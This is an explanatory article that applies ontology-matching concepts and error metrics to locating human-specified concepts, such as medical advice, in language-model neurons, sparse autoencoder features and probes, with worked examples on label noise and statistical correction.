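# Matching human concept specifications to concepts inside a neural network, with measurable error

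## The matching problem in ontologies and in neural networks

Concept matching in neural networks means finding which part of a trained network represents a concept that a person has specified, and stating how good the match is. For example, a company may want to know when its language model, a neural network that produces text, gives customers medical advice. Its engineers can read every number the model computes to produce a reply, but the numbers have no descriptions. One number may rise whenever the reply contains medical advice and stay near zero otherwise. Alternatively, several numbers may each cover part of the concept, the closest one may track health in general, or nothing in the model may come close.

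Ontology matching is an older field that works on a similar problem. When two organisations describe the same things in different vocabularies, it finds which concepts in one correspond to which in the other. *OntoAligner-Ensemble* (Babaei Giglou, Auer and colleagues, 2026) traces the field to research on artificial intelligence and databases in the 1980s and 1990s. The field has precise definitions, a stock of methods and more than twenty years of public contests. Only some of this carries over to neural networks, but the definitions do so almost unchanged.

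### Correspondences and alignments

An ontology is a set of concepts with stated relations between them, such as "every dog is an animal". A database schema does the same for tables and columns, but usually leaves the meaning of its terms implicit. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2013), in *Ontology Matching*, treat the two together because the same methods often work on both. In their example, an online shop buys a competitor. The shop's catalogue has the classes Product, Book and Person, and the competitor's has Monograph and Human. To make the two catalogues searchable as one, the shop first has to establish that Book is more general than Monograph and that Person is less general than Human.

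Each such statement is a correspondence. Shvaiko and Euzenat wrote it as a tuple in *Ten Challenges for Ontology Matching* (2008). Without its identifier, and in a slightly different order, the tuple is

(e, e′, r, n)

where e is an entity of the first ontology, e′ an entity of the second, r the relation between them (equivalent, more general, disjoint and so on) and n a confidence, typically between 0 and 1. So (Book, Monograph, more general, 0.9) asserts with confidence 0.9 that Book is more general than Monograph. Note that n is about whether the relation holds, which is different from how much the two concepts resemble each other. One can be almost certain that two concepts merely overlap.

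An alignment is a set of correspondences between two vocabularies. This sense of the word is unrelated to the alignment of AI with human values. Euzenat and Shvaiko took it from molecular sequence alignment in biology, according to *Terminology*, the glossary of their book *Ontology Matching* (2007).

In the company's request, e is the concept "gives medical advice", e′ is some part of the language model, r is the relation between the two, and n is a level of confidence that somebody can defend. The term e′ needs explaining, because a language model contains no list of entities to choose from.

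### What stands in for the second ontology

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a long list of numbers for every token. These lists are the layer's activity. A unit is any part of the model that gives one number per input. The simplest unit is a neuron, which is a single entry in one of these lists. A direction is a weighted sum of many entries.

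Some units come from a second model trained on the network's activity. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a large set of components, using only a few at a time. Each component is called a sparse autoencoder feature, and its strength on a given input is again one number. A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a concept from the model's activity, and its output also counts as a unit. Each token has its own activity, so researchers must also choose how to get one number for a whole text, for instance by taking the highest value over its tokens.

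Concepts and units each pick out a set of inputs. A concept's extension is the set of everything it applies to. In *Ontology matching tutorial*, Euzenat and Shvaiko (2014) write the extension as a function, ε: C → E, from concepts to instances. They allow an instance to be an object, a document indexed under the concept, or a person who uses the concept. For "gives medical advice", the instances are texts, and the target concept works as a function that gives each text a yes-or-no label or a probability of showing the concept. A unit's extension is the set of texts on which its activation exceeds some threshold. The probing set is the set of texts on which a researcher compares the two extensions.

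### Four kinds of evidence

A matcher is a program that proposes correspondences. It can use the concepts' names, the structure around them, the instances they share, and background knowledge from outside the two ontologies. Euzenat and Shvaiko's classification is finer, separating logical reasoning from the rest of structure and putting outside resources in their own category, "context-based".

Names are the easiest evidence to use. A common measure, edit distance, counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another and divides by the length of the longer string. Turning "NKN" into "Nikon" takes two insertions, so the distance is 2/5, or 0.4. Cruder tests check whether one name begins or ends with the other, but they also match unrelated words. In Euzenat and Shvaiko's examples, the prefix test correctly pairs "net" with "network" but also pairs "hot" with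 "hotel", and the suffix test pairs "ID" with "PID" but also "word" with "sword".

The structure of the ontologies can help when class names don't reveal a match. Two classes are more likely to match if the classes around them match, and some algorithms apply this rule repeatedly, spreading similarity through both ontologies until the scores settle. Where an ontology states definitions in logic, a program can deduce a correspondence. Euzenat and Shvaiko give an example in which one ontology defines a micro-company as a company with at most five employees, and the other defines an SME as a firm with at most ten associates. If company and firm are equivalent and every associate is an employee, then a micro-company has at most five associates, so every micro-company is an SME. This deduction doesn't require comparing the strings "micro-company" and "SME", which have almost nothing in common.

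Background knowledge can be as simple as a dictionary. WordNet, a large database of English word meanings, lists "quantity" and "amount" as synonyms. Medical matchers use the Unified Medical Language System in the same way. Exmo's *Ontology matching*, an overview from Euzenat's research group, describes a more ambitious method that uses outside ontologies. The matcher anchors both concepts in these ontologies, finds a path between the anchors, and combines the relations along the path. In the group's experiments, longer paths found more correspondences that were correct or merely imprecise, and only slightly more that were wrong.

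The last kind of evidence is the items people have filed under each concept, rather than the concept's name. If nearly every item under Monograph in one shop is under Book in the other, this suggests that Book is the more general class. The method needs items that both catalogues contain. If each shop keeps its own records, someone must first work out which records describe the same item, a task that database researchers call record linkage.

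### How well matchers do, and how much of it is names

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has publicly compared ontology matchers since 2004. The organisers give participants pairs of ontologies and score each matcher's output against a reference alignment, the set of correspondences they accept as correct. Alignment precision (P) is the share of a matcher's proposals that are in the reference. Alignment recall (R) is the share of the reference that the matcher proposed. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participating systems (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*).

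Its best-known task is anatomy. Systems match 2,744 classes of mouse anatomy with 3,304 classes of human anatomy, which makes about nine million possible pairs, of which roughly 1,500 are in the reference. The organisers also compute "recall+", which is recall on the correspondences whose two names differ. These are some of the 2025 scores:

| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F-measure | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
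| StringEquiv (identical names only) | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.000 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.602 |
| LogMapLLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

In the first row, a program that only pairs identical names finds 62% of the matches in the reference and makes almost no mistakes. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026), the task description, attributes the many easy matches to manual harmonisation of the two ontologies, and adds that a good share of the rest require careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge.

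Two of the systems in the table use language models. LogMapLLM adds a language model to the older LogMap, which raised precision but barely changed recall. Agent-OM relies on language models throughout. *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes one version that runs on commercial models and a cheaper one that runs on open-source models. Neither system scored as high as Matcha. Babaei Giglou and colleagues got a similar result in 2026 with three small models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Each scored an F-measure of 0.88 to 0.89 on anatomy, and a majority vote reached 0.916. Since all three were small, cheap models, these scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do.

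Anatomy also favours the systems being tested, because its reference alignment is public and has been in use since 2007, and the rules let developers tune their systems on it. On the conference track, where systems match ontologies about organising conferences, the best F-measure in 2025 was 0.65. On a new track that includes relations other than equivalence, the best average under exact scoring was 0.19. The organisers describe a performance plateau for existing strategies.

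The references are also incomplete. Qiang, Wang and Taylor (2026) point out in *Crowd-OM* that matchers built on language models propose correspondences that the references lack, and that scoring these disputed cases as errors distorts the results. On anatomy, the organisers counted about 57 of Agent-OM's 1,396 proposals as wrong. It is unclear how many of those a panel of anatomists would accept.

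A score against a reference also doesn't measure whether the correspondences are logically consistent with each other. An alignment is coherent if every class that could have members before still can after the alignment is added to both ontologies. For example, an alignment is incoherent if it places a class under two others that can't share a member. On the 2025 anatomy task, only four of the eleven systems produced coherent alignments, and all four were versions of LogMap. Matcha had the best F-measure, but its alignment was not coherent.

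### Matching without names

A neuron's only name is its position, such as "neuron 1,031 in layer 17". One OAEI track comes close to this situation. It contains 50,435 records, each linking some drugs, some genetic factors and an effect on patients. The records have no labels, so a matcher can use only what each record links to.

No system registered for this track in 2025, so Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues tried several systems submitted to other tracks. LogMap matched none of the records. When the organisers added labels to the records, LogMap produced alignments, but changing what the records linked to did not change its output, so the organisers concluded that it was relying on labels alone. Matcha could match a pair of unlabelled records in a small test but ran out of memory on every full task. Both are mature tools, and LogMap had one of the better scores on the conference track, but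 they mostly fail without labels.

Matching is harder in a language model, because most of the other evidence is missing too. An ontology states that every dog is an animal, but the links between a model's units are numerical weights, so the program that worked out the relation between micro-companies and SMEs would have nothing to reason from. Background knowledge is also of little use, since WordNet has no entries for neurons. One can have a language model describe a unit from the texts that activate it, then match that description to the concept. This gives the unit a name, but the name comes from the instances and can't be better than the selection of texts behind it.

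Shared instances are easier to get for networks than for catalogues, because the target concept and the unit take the same inputs. A researcher can label whether a text gives medical advice, run the same text through the model and record whether the unit was active, without having to decide which records describe the same item. The researcher can also add texts for as long as somebody is willing to label them, whereas two shops share only the items they both stock.

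The analogy is weaker in two places. A cataloguer either files a book under Monograph or doesn't, but a unit's activity varies by degree, so its extension depends on the threshold the researcher sets. The researcher also chooses the texts. A unit that matches the concept perfectly on newspaper articles might behave differently on chat messages, so any score depends on both the unit and the probing set.

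### A running example

Suppose the company collects a probing set of 10,000 texts and has people label each one. The concept "gives medical advice" is present in 400. For any unit, with its threshold fixed, every text falls into one of four cells:

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | a | b |
| Unit inactive | c | d |

The unit's precision is a/(a + b), the share of texts activating the unit that show the concept. Its recall is a/(a + c), the share of texts showing the concept that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard measure, is a/(a + b + c), the number of texts in both extensions divided by the number in either.

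In an invented example with three units, Unit A is active on 500 texts, 320 of which show the concept. Unit B is active on only 100 texts, all of which show it. Unit C is active on 2,000 texts, including all 400 that show it.

| Unit | a | b | c | d | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 320 | 180 | 80 | 9,420 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 300 | 9,600 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
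| C | 400 | 1,600 | 0 | 8,000 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

Unit A is active on 500 texts, and 400 texts contain the concept. The two sets share 320 texts, so their union has 500 + 400 − 320 = 580 texts, and the IoU is 320/580, or about 0.55.

Unit A is the best match by IoU, while B and C score about equally badly for opposite reasons. Unit B is active only on medical advice but misses three quarters of it, so it might stand for something narrower, such as instructions about doses. Unit C is active on all the medical advice and on 1,600 other texts, so it might stand for health in general. A company would choose B for an alarm with no false alerts, or C to send every doubtful reply to a human reviewer. Choosing the relation r means deciding whether to record B and C as narrower and broader concepts or as poor copies of the target.

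The three scores are tied together. Dividing (a + b + c) by a gives

1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

so two of them fix the remaining one, and IoU can never exceed the smaller of precision and recall. When one of the two is perfect, IoU equals the other, which is why B's IoU is the same as its recall and C's is the same as its precision. The cell d appears in none of the formulas. That is deliberate for a rare concept: a unit that was never active at all would still agree with the labels on 9,600 of the 10,000 texts.

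### Scores of a unit and scores of an alignment

The names precision and recall cause confusion in two ways. First, papers on neural networks swap them. The definitions above treat the unit as a detector and the human labels as the truth. A researcher who wants to know how well a description such as "medical advice" predicts a unit's activity may instead treat the description as the detector and the activity as the truth. Unit A then has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.64 on the same counts. IoU stays at 0.55 because it treats the two extensions alike. Readers can tell which definition a paper uses by checking whether the denominator for precision is the number of texts that activate the unit or the number that show the concept.

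The other problem is that the OAEI's precision and recall count correspondences, whereas a unit's scores count texts. Suppose the company specifies 50 concepts, of which 45 have an acceptable counterpart in the model. A method proposes a unit for 40 of the concepts, and 30 of these proposals are right. The alignment precision is 30/40, or 0.75, and the alignment recall is 30/45, or 0.67. Neither figure measures how good any single match is. All 30 correct proposals could be units like A, for which more than a third of the activating texts are false positives.

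Alignment scores also do not measure how close a wrong match is. Exmo notes that two alignments can have the same precision and recall even when one is very close to the expected result and the other is far from it, because each correspondence counts as simply right or wrong. Wrongly proposing a unit for veterinary advice would lower the scores as much as wrongly proposing one for French cooking. The unit's own scores do reflect the difference if the probing set contains texts of both kinds.

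An alignment score also needs a reference alignment. Experts have curated the OAEI's references, some of them for nearly two decades. Nobody has a list of the correct units for an ordinary language model. The company can directly compute the four-cell table for one unit at a time, and that table depends on the labels people gave the 10,000 texts.

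## Specifying the target concept and labelling examples of it

Two people who label 10,000 texts for "gives medical advice" will soon disagree. One may count "drink plenty of water", or a dosage copied from a packet, and the other may not. Social scientists have the same problem when they sort speeches or news articles into categories. They usually address it with a codebook, a written set of instructions that every labeller follows. A specification for concept matching can also be written as a codebook.

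### What a specification contains

A specification starts with a definition that states which meaning the company wants. For example, the definition "the reply recommends what a particular person should do about a health condition" excludes general facts about diabetes. Positive examples illustrate the definition, and inclusion and exclusion rules cover doubtful cases.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, measured how much such rules help. The three authors independently labelled 100 texts under a brief codebook, then labelled them again under one with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha,

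α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The authors wrote the new rules themselves and had seen the texts before, so other labellers might gain less.

A specification also needs near misses, which are texts that resemble the positive examples but lack the concept, and it should name closely related broader and narrower concepts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses an example with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the first three. If the probing set contained only those three, the labels for "pet" and "animal" would be identical, and no score could distinguish the two concepts. For medical advice, the probing set should therefore include general health information (broader), instructions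 about doses (narrower) and veterinary advice (a near miss).

Mistakes in ontology matching also tend to be close to the right answer. In *OAEI-LLM-T*, Qiang, Taylor and colleagues (2025) sorted the incorrect matches that ten language models produced on the anatomy task. Most were either debatable or a subclass of the correct class, and very few were unrelated to it, although a language model did the sorting.

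Finally, the specification should state which population of inputs it covers, because the same words can mean different things in different contexts. Qiang and colleagues' *Crowd-OM* gives the example of "NCI", which usually stands for the National Cancer Institute but in Australian research more likely means the National Computational Infrastructure. For the company, the population of inputs is its own customer conversations.

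### How far people agree

Three people created the reference alignments for the OAEI's conference track, and every correspondence in them has a confidence of 1. In *Conference v2.0*, Cheatham and Hitzler (2014) checked these alignments against the judgments of a larger group. They first collected 757 candidate matches, but their experts declined to judge all of them. They then kept only the reference matches that at least one of 15 good matchers had missed, and 13 experts answered yes or no to each of the remaining 168.

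A majority of the experts accepted 106 of the 168 matches. They were unanimous on only 9 and split seven to six on 40. The average gap between the yes and no shares was 43 percentage points, which is between the gaps for a nine-to-four and a ten-to-three vote. Only 38% of the experts accepted that "Attendee" means the same as "Delegate", a match the official reference treats as certain.

Cheatham and Hitzler then re-scored the matchers in two ways. The first simply dropped the matches that most experts rejected. The second used the share of experts who accepted each match, b, and the confidence the matcher gave it, s, in a continuous version of the F-measure:

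F = 2Σbs / (2Σbs + Σ|b − s|)

| Matcher | F, original reference | F, majority of experts | F, weighted by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| LogMap | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| YAM++ | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

All 15 matchers improved under the majority vote, partly because the experts could remove matches from the reference but not add any. Under the weighted score, YAM++ and LogMap fell from the top three to the bottom three because both give middling confidence even to pairs with identical names.

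Labellers of texts disagree about as much. Nakamura and colleagues took one concept from each of 14 political science studies and labelled 100 texts for each. Alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. The labellers had no training and did not discuss hard cases, so a practised team would probably do better. When a concept is rare, raw agreement can be high even though alpha is low. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and the labellers agreed on more than 85% of texts while alpha was below 0.45. Medical advice is even rarer, at 4% of the company's texts.

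### Four sources of labels

A curated dataset comes with labels that someone has already checked, but they follow the dataset's own definition of the concept, which may differ from the one being specified. For example, a dataset of health conversations might count every mention of a drug as advice. Checked labels can also be wrong, like some of the correspondences in the OAEI's reference alignments.

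Crowd workers can apply the company's own definition cheaply. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a cost of $0.72 to check one description of one neuron, with two people rating each of 90 inputs. Single ratings are noisy, so they need to be combined. Cheatham and Hitzler paid 40 workers $134.40 in total to judge the same 168 matches, and the workers' shares of yes votes came close to the experts'. The best workers are hard to identify. *Crowd-OM* weights workers by their scores on questions with known answers, which helped in simulations. But when Cheatham and Hitzler kept only the ten workers who scored highest on nine such questions, that group did no better on the unclear matches than ten workers chosen at random.

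Language models are the cheapest labellers, but the evidence on their accuracy is mixed. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models the same codebooks as the human coders. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, the humans' average alpha with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. Crowd workers scored lower. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) scored 19 models against the published labels of 18 datasets. The best model's median macro-F1 (the F-measure averaged over the possible labels) was 0.67. On 9 of 17 tasks, even the best of the 19 scored lower than an older, much smaller classifier trained on examples from the dataset.

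The gap was widest on empathy in peer-support conversations, where the trained classifier scored 0.72 and the best language model scored 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 expected from random guessing. The dataset's labels may follow conventions that its short instructions do not convey and that only a classifier trained on examples can learn. Several of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, so their scores may understate their ability. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reported a negative result on 567 descriptions of rituals. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend a small human-labelled set for every new concept, since good performance on one concept does little to predict performance on the next.

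Researchers can also get the result they prefer by choosing which model and prompt to label with. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that in 96% of cases, at least one pairing of model and prompt could produce a false conclusion. The figure was 67% when only top models were allowed. A company should therefore choose its labelling model and prompt before it looks at any unit's score, and not change them afterwards.

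The remaining source is generated inputs. A researcher asks a model to write texts that give medical advice, labels them as positive and treats an existing collection as negative. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that some of the supposed negatives also contain the concept. Suppose the company adds 400 generated texts to 9,600 customer conversations, of which 4%, or 384, give medical advice. A unit that detects medical advice perfectly is active on 784 texts, but only 400 of them have a positive label, so its IoU is 400/784, or 0.51. A separate labeller that checks every text, including the negatives, avoids this error.

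### What label errors do to a score

Suppose the company replaces its human labellers with a model that has 90% sensitivity (it marks 90% of the texts that show the concept) and 95% specificity (it leaves 95% of the others unmarked). Of the 400 texts with medical advice, it marks 360. Of the 9,600 without, it wrongly marks 5%, or 480. Only 360 of the 840 texts it marks, or 43%, contain medical advice. False marks outnumber correct ones, despite the low error rates, because only 4% of all the texts contain medical advice.

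Now take a unit that is active on exactly the 400 true cases. It shares 360 texts with the labels, and the union is 400 + 840 − 360 = 880, so its measured IoU is 360/880, or 0.41. The same labels also distort the scores of units A, B and C from the running example:

| Unit | IoU with correct labels | IoU with the model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect unit | 1 | 0.41 |
| A | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| B (narrow) | 0.25 | 0.11 |
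| C (broad) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Units B and C have swapped places. A narrow unit does not activate on most of the falsely marked texts, so these count as misses, while a broad unit activates on some of them by chance.

These figures assume independent label errors, meaning that the labeller's chance of a mistake depends only on whether the concept is present, not on whether the unit is active. This assumption is doubtful when the labeller and the network under study are both language models, because they may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, a unit is active on exactly the 840 marked texts, so its measured IoU is 1 although its true IoU is 0.41.

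### Correcting a rate for known error rates

If the labeller's error rates are known, simple algebra can undo their effect on a rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a short derivation. Let π be the true share of texts with the concept, p the share the labeller marks, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The marked texts are the true cases it catches plus the false marks:

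p = Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p is 0.084, so π = (0.084 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.04, which recovers the true count of 400 cases. The same formula works within a subgroup, so it can also correct a unit's precision. Unit A is active on 500 texts, and the labeller marks 297 of them, or 0.594. The corrected precision is (0.594 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.64, the true value. With both corrected figures, unit A's IoU is again 0.55.

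For a rare concept, the estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If the company believed the specificity was 94% instead of 95%, it would estimate 286 true cases instead of 400. Below 91.6%, the estimate would be negative. Edwards and colleagues show the same sensitivity in real data. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test, and the correction lowers this to 2.4%. But the specificity was estimated from only 32 people, and the standard error of the corrected figure is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the figure.

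The correction also becomes unstable as Se + Sp − 1 approaches zero, the point at which the labeller does no better than chance. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that this quantity can change a lot between settings. For one model grading biology answers, it was 0.38 on one system's answers and 0.09 on another's. Reusing one set of error rates for both systems could make the better one look worse.

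A labeller's error rates can also vary within a single probing set. Unit A's false positives are probably near misses, such as general health information, which the labeller is more likely to mislabel. If its specificity on those texts is 80%, it marks 324 of unit A's 500 texts as examples of the concept, and a correction that assumes 95% specificity gives a precision of 0.70 instead of the true 0.64. Measuring the error rates separately on the texts that activate the unit corrects this.

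### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, does not need constant error rates. It needs a small random sample, from the same population as the large set, that both people and the model have labelled. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Compute the share of texts the model marks in the large set. Here it is 840 of 10,000, or 8.4%.
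2. On the small sample, subtract the share people mark from the share the model marks. Suppose people label another 1,000 texts and mark 40, while the model marks 84. The difference is 4.4 points.
3. Subtract this difference from the first figure: 8.4 − 4.4 = 4.0%.

The company can correct an IoU by doing the same for the share of texts on which the unit is active and the concept is present. It can measure the unit's activity without labels.

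The method is valid however bad the model's labels are, but it isn't always worth using. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, its intervals can be wider than those from the human labels alone. *PPI++* therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a weight λ, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for all these methods. Applied to the running example, they give these 95% margins around the estimate of 4.0%:

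| Method | Margin, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels alone | ±1.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from the same 1,000 | ±1.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.5 |
| PPI++ (λ ≈ 0.39) | ±1.0 |

Only PPI++ does better than ignoring the model's labels. Its gain is equivalent to having about 1,500 human labels instead of 1,000, which is useful but modest for a labeller with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. A labeller with higher specificity would help more. The precision of a single unit's score is a separate sampling question, because the small sample contains only about 50 texts that activate unit A and 10 that activate unit B.

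### Texts without a settled label

Both corrections treat the human label as the truth, which is questionable when careful readers disagree about a text. Nakamura and colleagues suggest finding such texts by having several models label everything and checking where the models disagree. Their 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts where the human coders disagreed as on texts where the coders were unanimous. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes reserving experts' limited time for such texts and using their feedback to revise the codebook.

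Some texts will stay ambiguous under any codebook. For these, Nakamura and colleagues compute a rate twice, once with every ambiguous text labelled negative and once with every one labelled positive. Suppose 60 of the company's 400 positive texts and 100 of its negative texts are ambiguous. The share of texts with medical advice is then between 3.4% and 5.0%.

The same approach gives a range for IoU, which is 0.68 to 1 for a unit that is active on exactly the 400 texts labelled positive. The IoU is 1 if all the labels are correct. It is 0.68 if the 60 ambiguous positives are not medical advice and the 100 ambiguous negatives are, because the unit and the concept then share 340 texts out of a union of 500.

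## Choosing which parts of the model to search

An ontology matcher is given a list of candidates, but a researcher searching a language model has to decide what counts as a candidate. The usual choices, from most to least constrained, are single neurons, sparse autoencoder features, linear directions and small nonlinear classifiers.

A wider search can fit more concepts. A neuron is a direction in which every weight but one is zero, and a direction with a threshold is a very simple classifier. The best score on a given set of texts therefore can't fall as the search widens from neurons to directions to classifiers. However, a good score from a wider search is weaker evidence about the model.

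Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, and its smaller dictionaries have about 16,000 features per layer. If their thresholds are fixed, 16,000 features can produce at most 16,000 different labellings of 20 texts, out of about a million possible ones (2²⁰). A feature that reproduces the company's labels on all 20 texts is therefore unlikely to have done so by luck. Directions are far more flexible, because their weights can be chosen to fit the labels. If a layer has d numbers per text, some weighted sum with a threshold can reproduce almost any labelling of d + 1 texts, including a nonsensical one. A layer of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers per text, so a perfect fit to 3,000 training texts is no evidence that a direction matches the concept, and the direction must be tested on texts left out of the training.

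### Single neurons

Neurons are already parts of the model, so obtaining them requires no extra training or labels. However, many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of both superposition and single-concept neurons in language models.

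In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata treats the 90% as a rough figure because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When matching such a neuron to a concept, a higher activation threshold would tend to improve precision and reduce recall.

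*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to that essay, covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations to zero on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron studied. From the description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Medical advice is easy to distinguish from random text, whereas the company needs to distinguish it from general health information.

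Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when a prompt asks who wrote the last of the four Gospels. This neuron has a single effect on the output, but its extension mixes computer security with the Bible, so it would have poor precision for either. Some of the recent favorable results about neurons therefore don't apply to a method that compares extensions with labels.

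*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This weakens the claim that neuron activity is sparse in absolute terms. The measurement doesn't test whether each neuron has one main job, which the same group plans to study next.

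The most relevant result for the company comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which selected neurons without any labelled examples and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels.

### Sparse autoencoder features

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to undo superposition. For a layer's activity x, a feature in Gemma Scope has the value

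z = w·x + b if this is at least θ, and 0 otherwise

where training sets the weights w, the offset b and the threshold θ. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from all the feature values. The training penalises two things, the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of features that are active. It uses no concept labels.

A feature is therefore a direction that comes with a threshold, so it picks out a definite set of tokens. The features also form a finite list that existed before anyone specified "gives medical advice", so a close match is less likely to be an artefact of fitting. However, the list is a property of the autoencoder, not the model, and a different autoencoder trained on the same layer might give a different list.

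In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired features across autoencoders one-to-one by the similarity of their weights. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features.

The size of the sparse autoencoder also matters. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that larger autoencoders contain features with information that smaller ones lack. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it broke many of them into parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no autoencoder size gives the one correct list of units.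 Larger autoencoders can also split a single feature into several narrower ones.

Two dictionaries can each contain real patterns in the model's activity and differ in which ones they include, so a feature found in only one may still be meaningful. But a company that finds a good match should look for it in a second dictionary trained from a different initialization. If the best match there has nearly the same extension, the match probably reflects the model. If the second dictionary has nothing similar, the company should record the match as specific to the first autoencoder. Neurons don't have this problem as long as the model stays fixed.

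Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, use "stability" differently, to mean how well the units within one dictionary can be told apart. By their measure, neurons have low stability, and the features in existing public dictionaries score higher but still well below the ideal. Their own sparse autoencoder variant scored above 98 out of 100 on every model they tried. That score doesn't show that a second training run would find the same features. Their finding about neurons doesn't directly contradict Tigges and colleagues, who use "neuron" only for the hidden units inside a layer's feed-forward block, while Hu and colleagues use it for every coordinate of the representation they study.

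Hu and colleagues then compared their units with HowNet, a knowledge base in which experts describe concepts using small elements of meaning called sememes. A few units matched a whole sememe, but more often several units from different layers each covered part of one. If the same is true of medical advice, a search for the single best feature in one layer will tend to find something like unit B, which has high precision and low recall.

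### Linear directions

With labelled texts, a researcher can fit a direction to the concept instead of choosing from a list. The simplest method is difference in means:

w = (average activity on texts with the concept) − (average activity on texts without it)

The score of a new text is w·x, where x is the activity it produces in the model. A linear probe uses the same kind of score but finds its weights by repeatedly adjusting them to predict the labels better. Either method gives a direction for any concept, even one the model doesn't represent, so getting a direction is not evidence that the model represents the concept, though good performance on new texts might be.

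*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods with sparse autoencoder features on two Gemma 2 models. It used 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. Each concept had 144 generated texts for training, half of them containing the concept, and about 72 for testing. The test texts included near misses that used a related word in another sense. The metric is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

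| Method | Uses labelled texts | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 |
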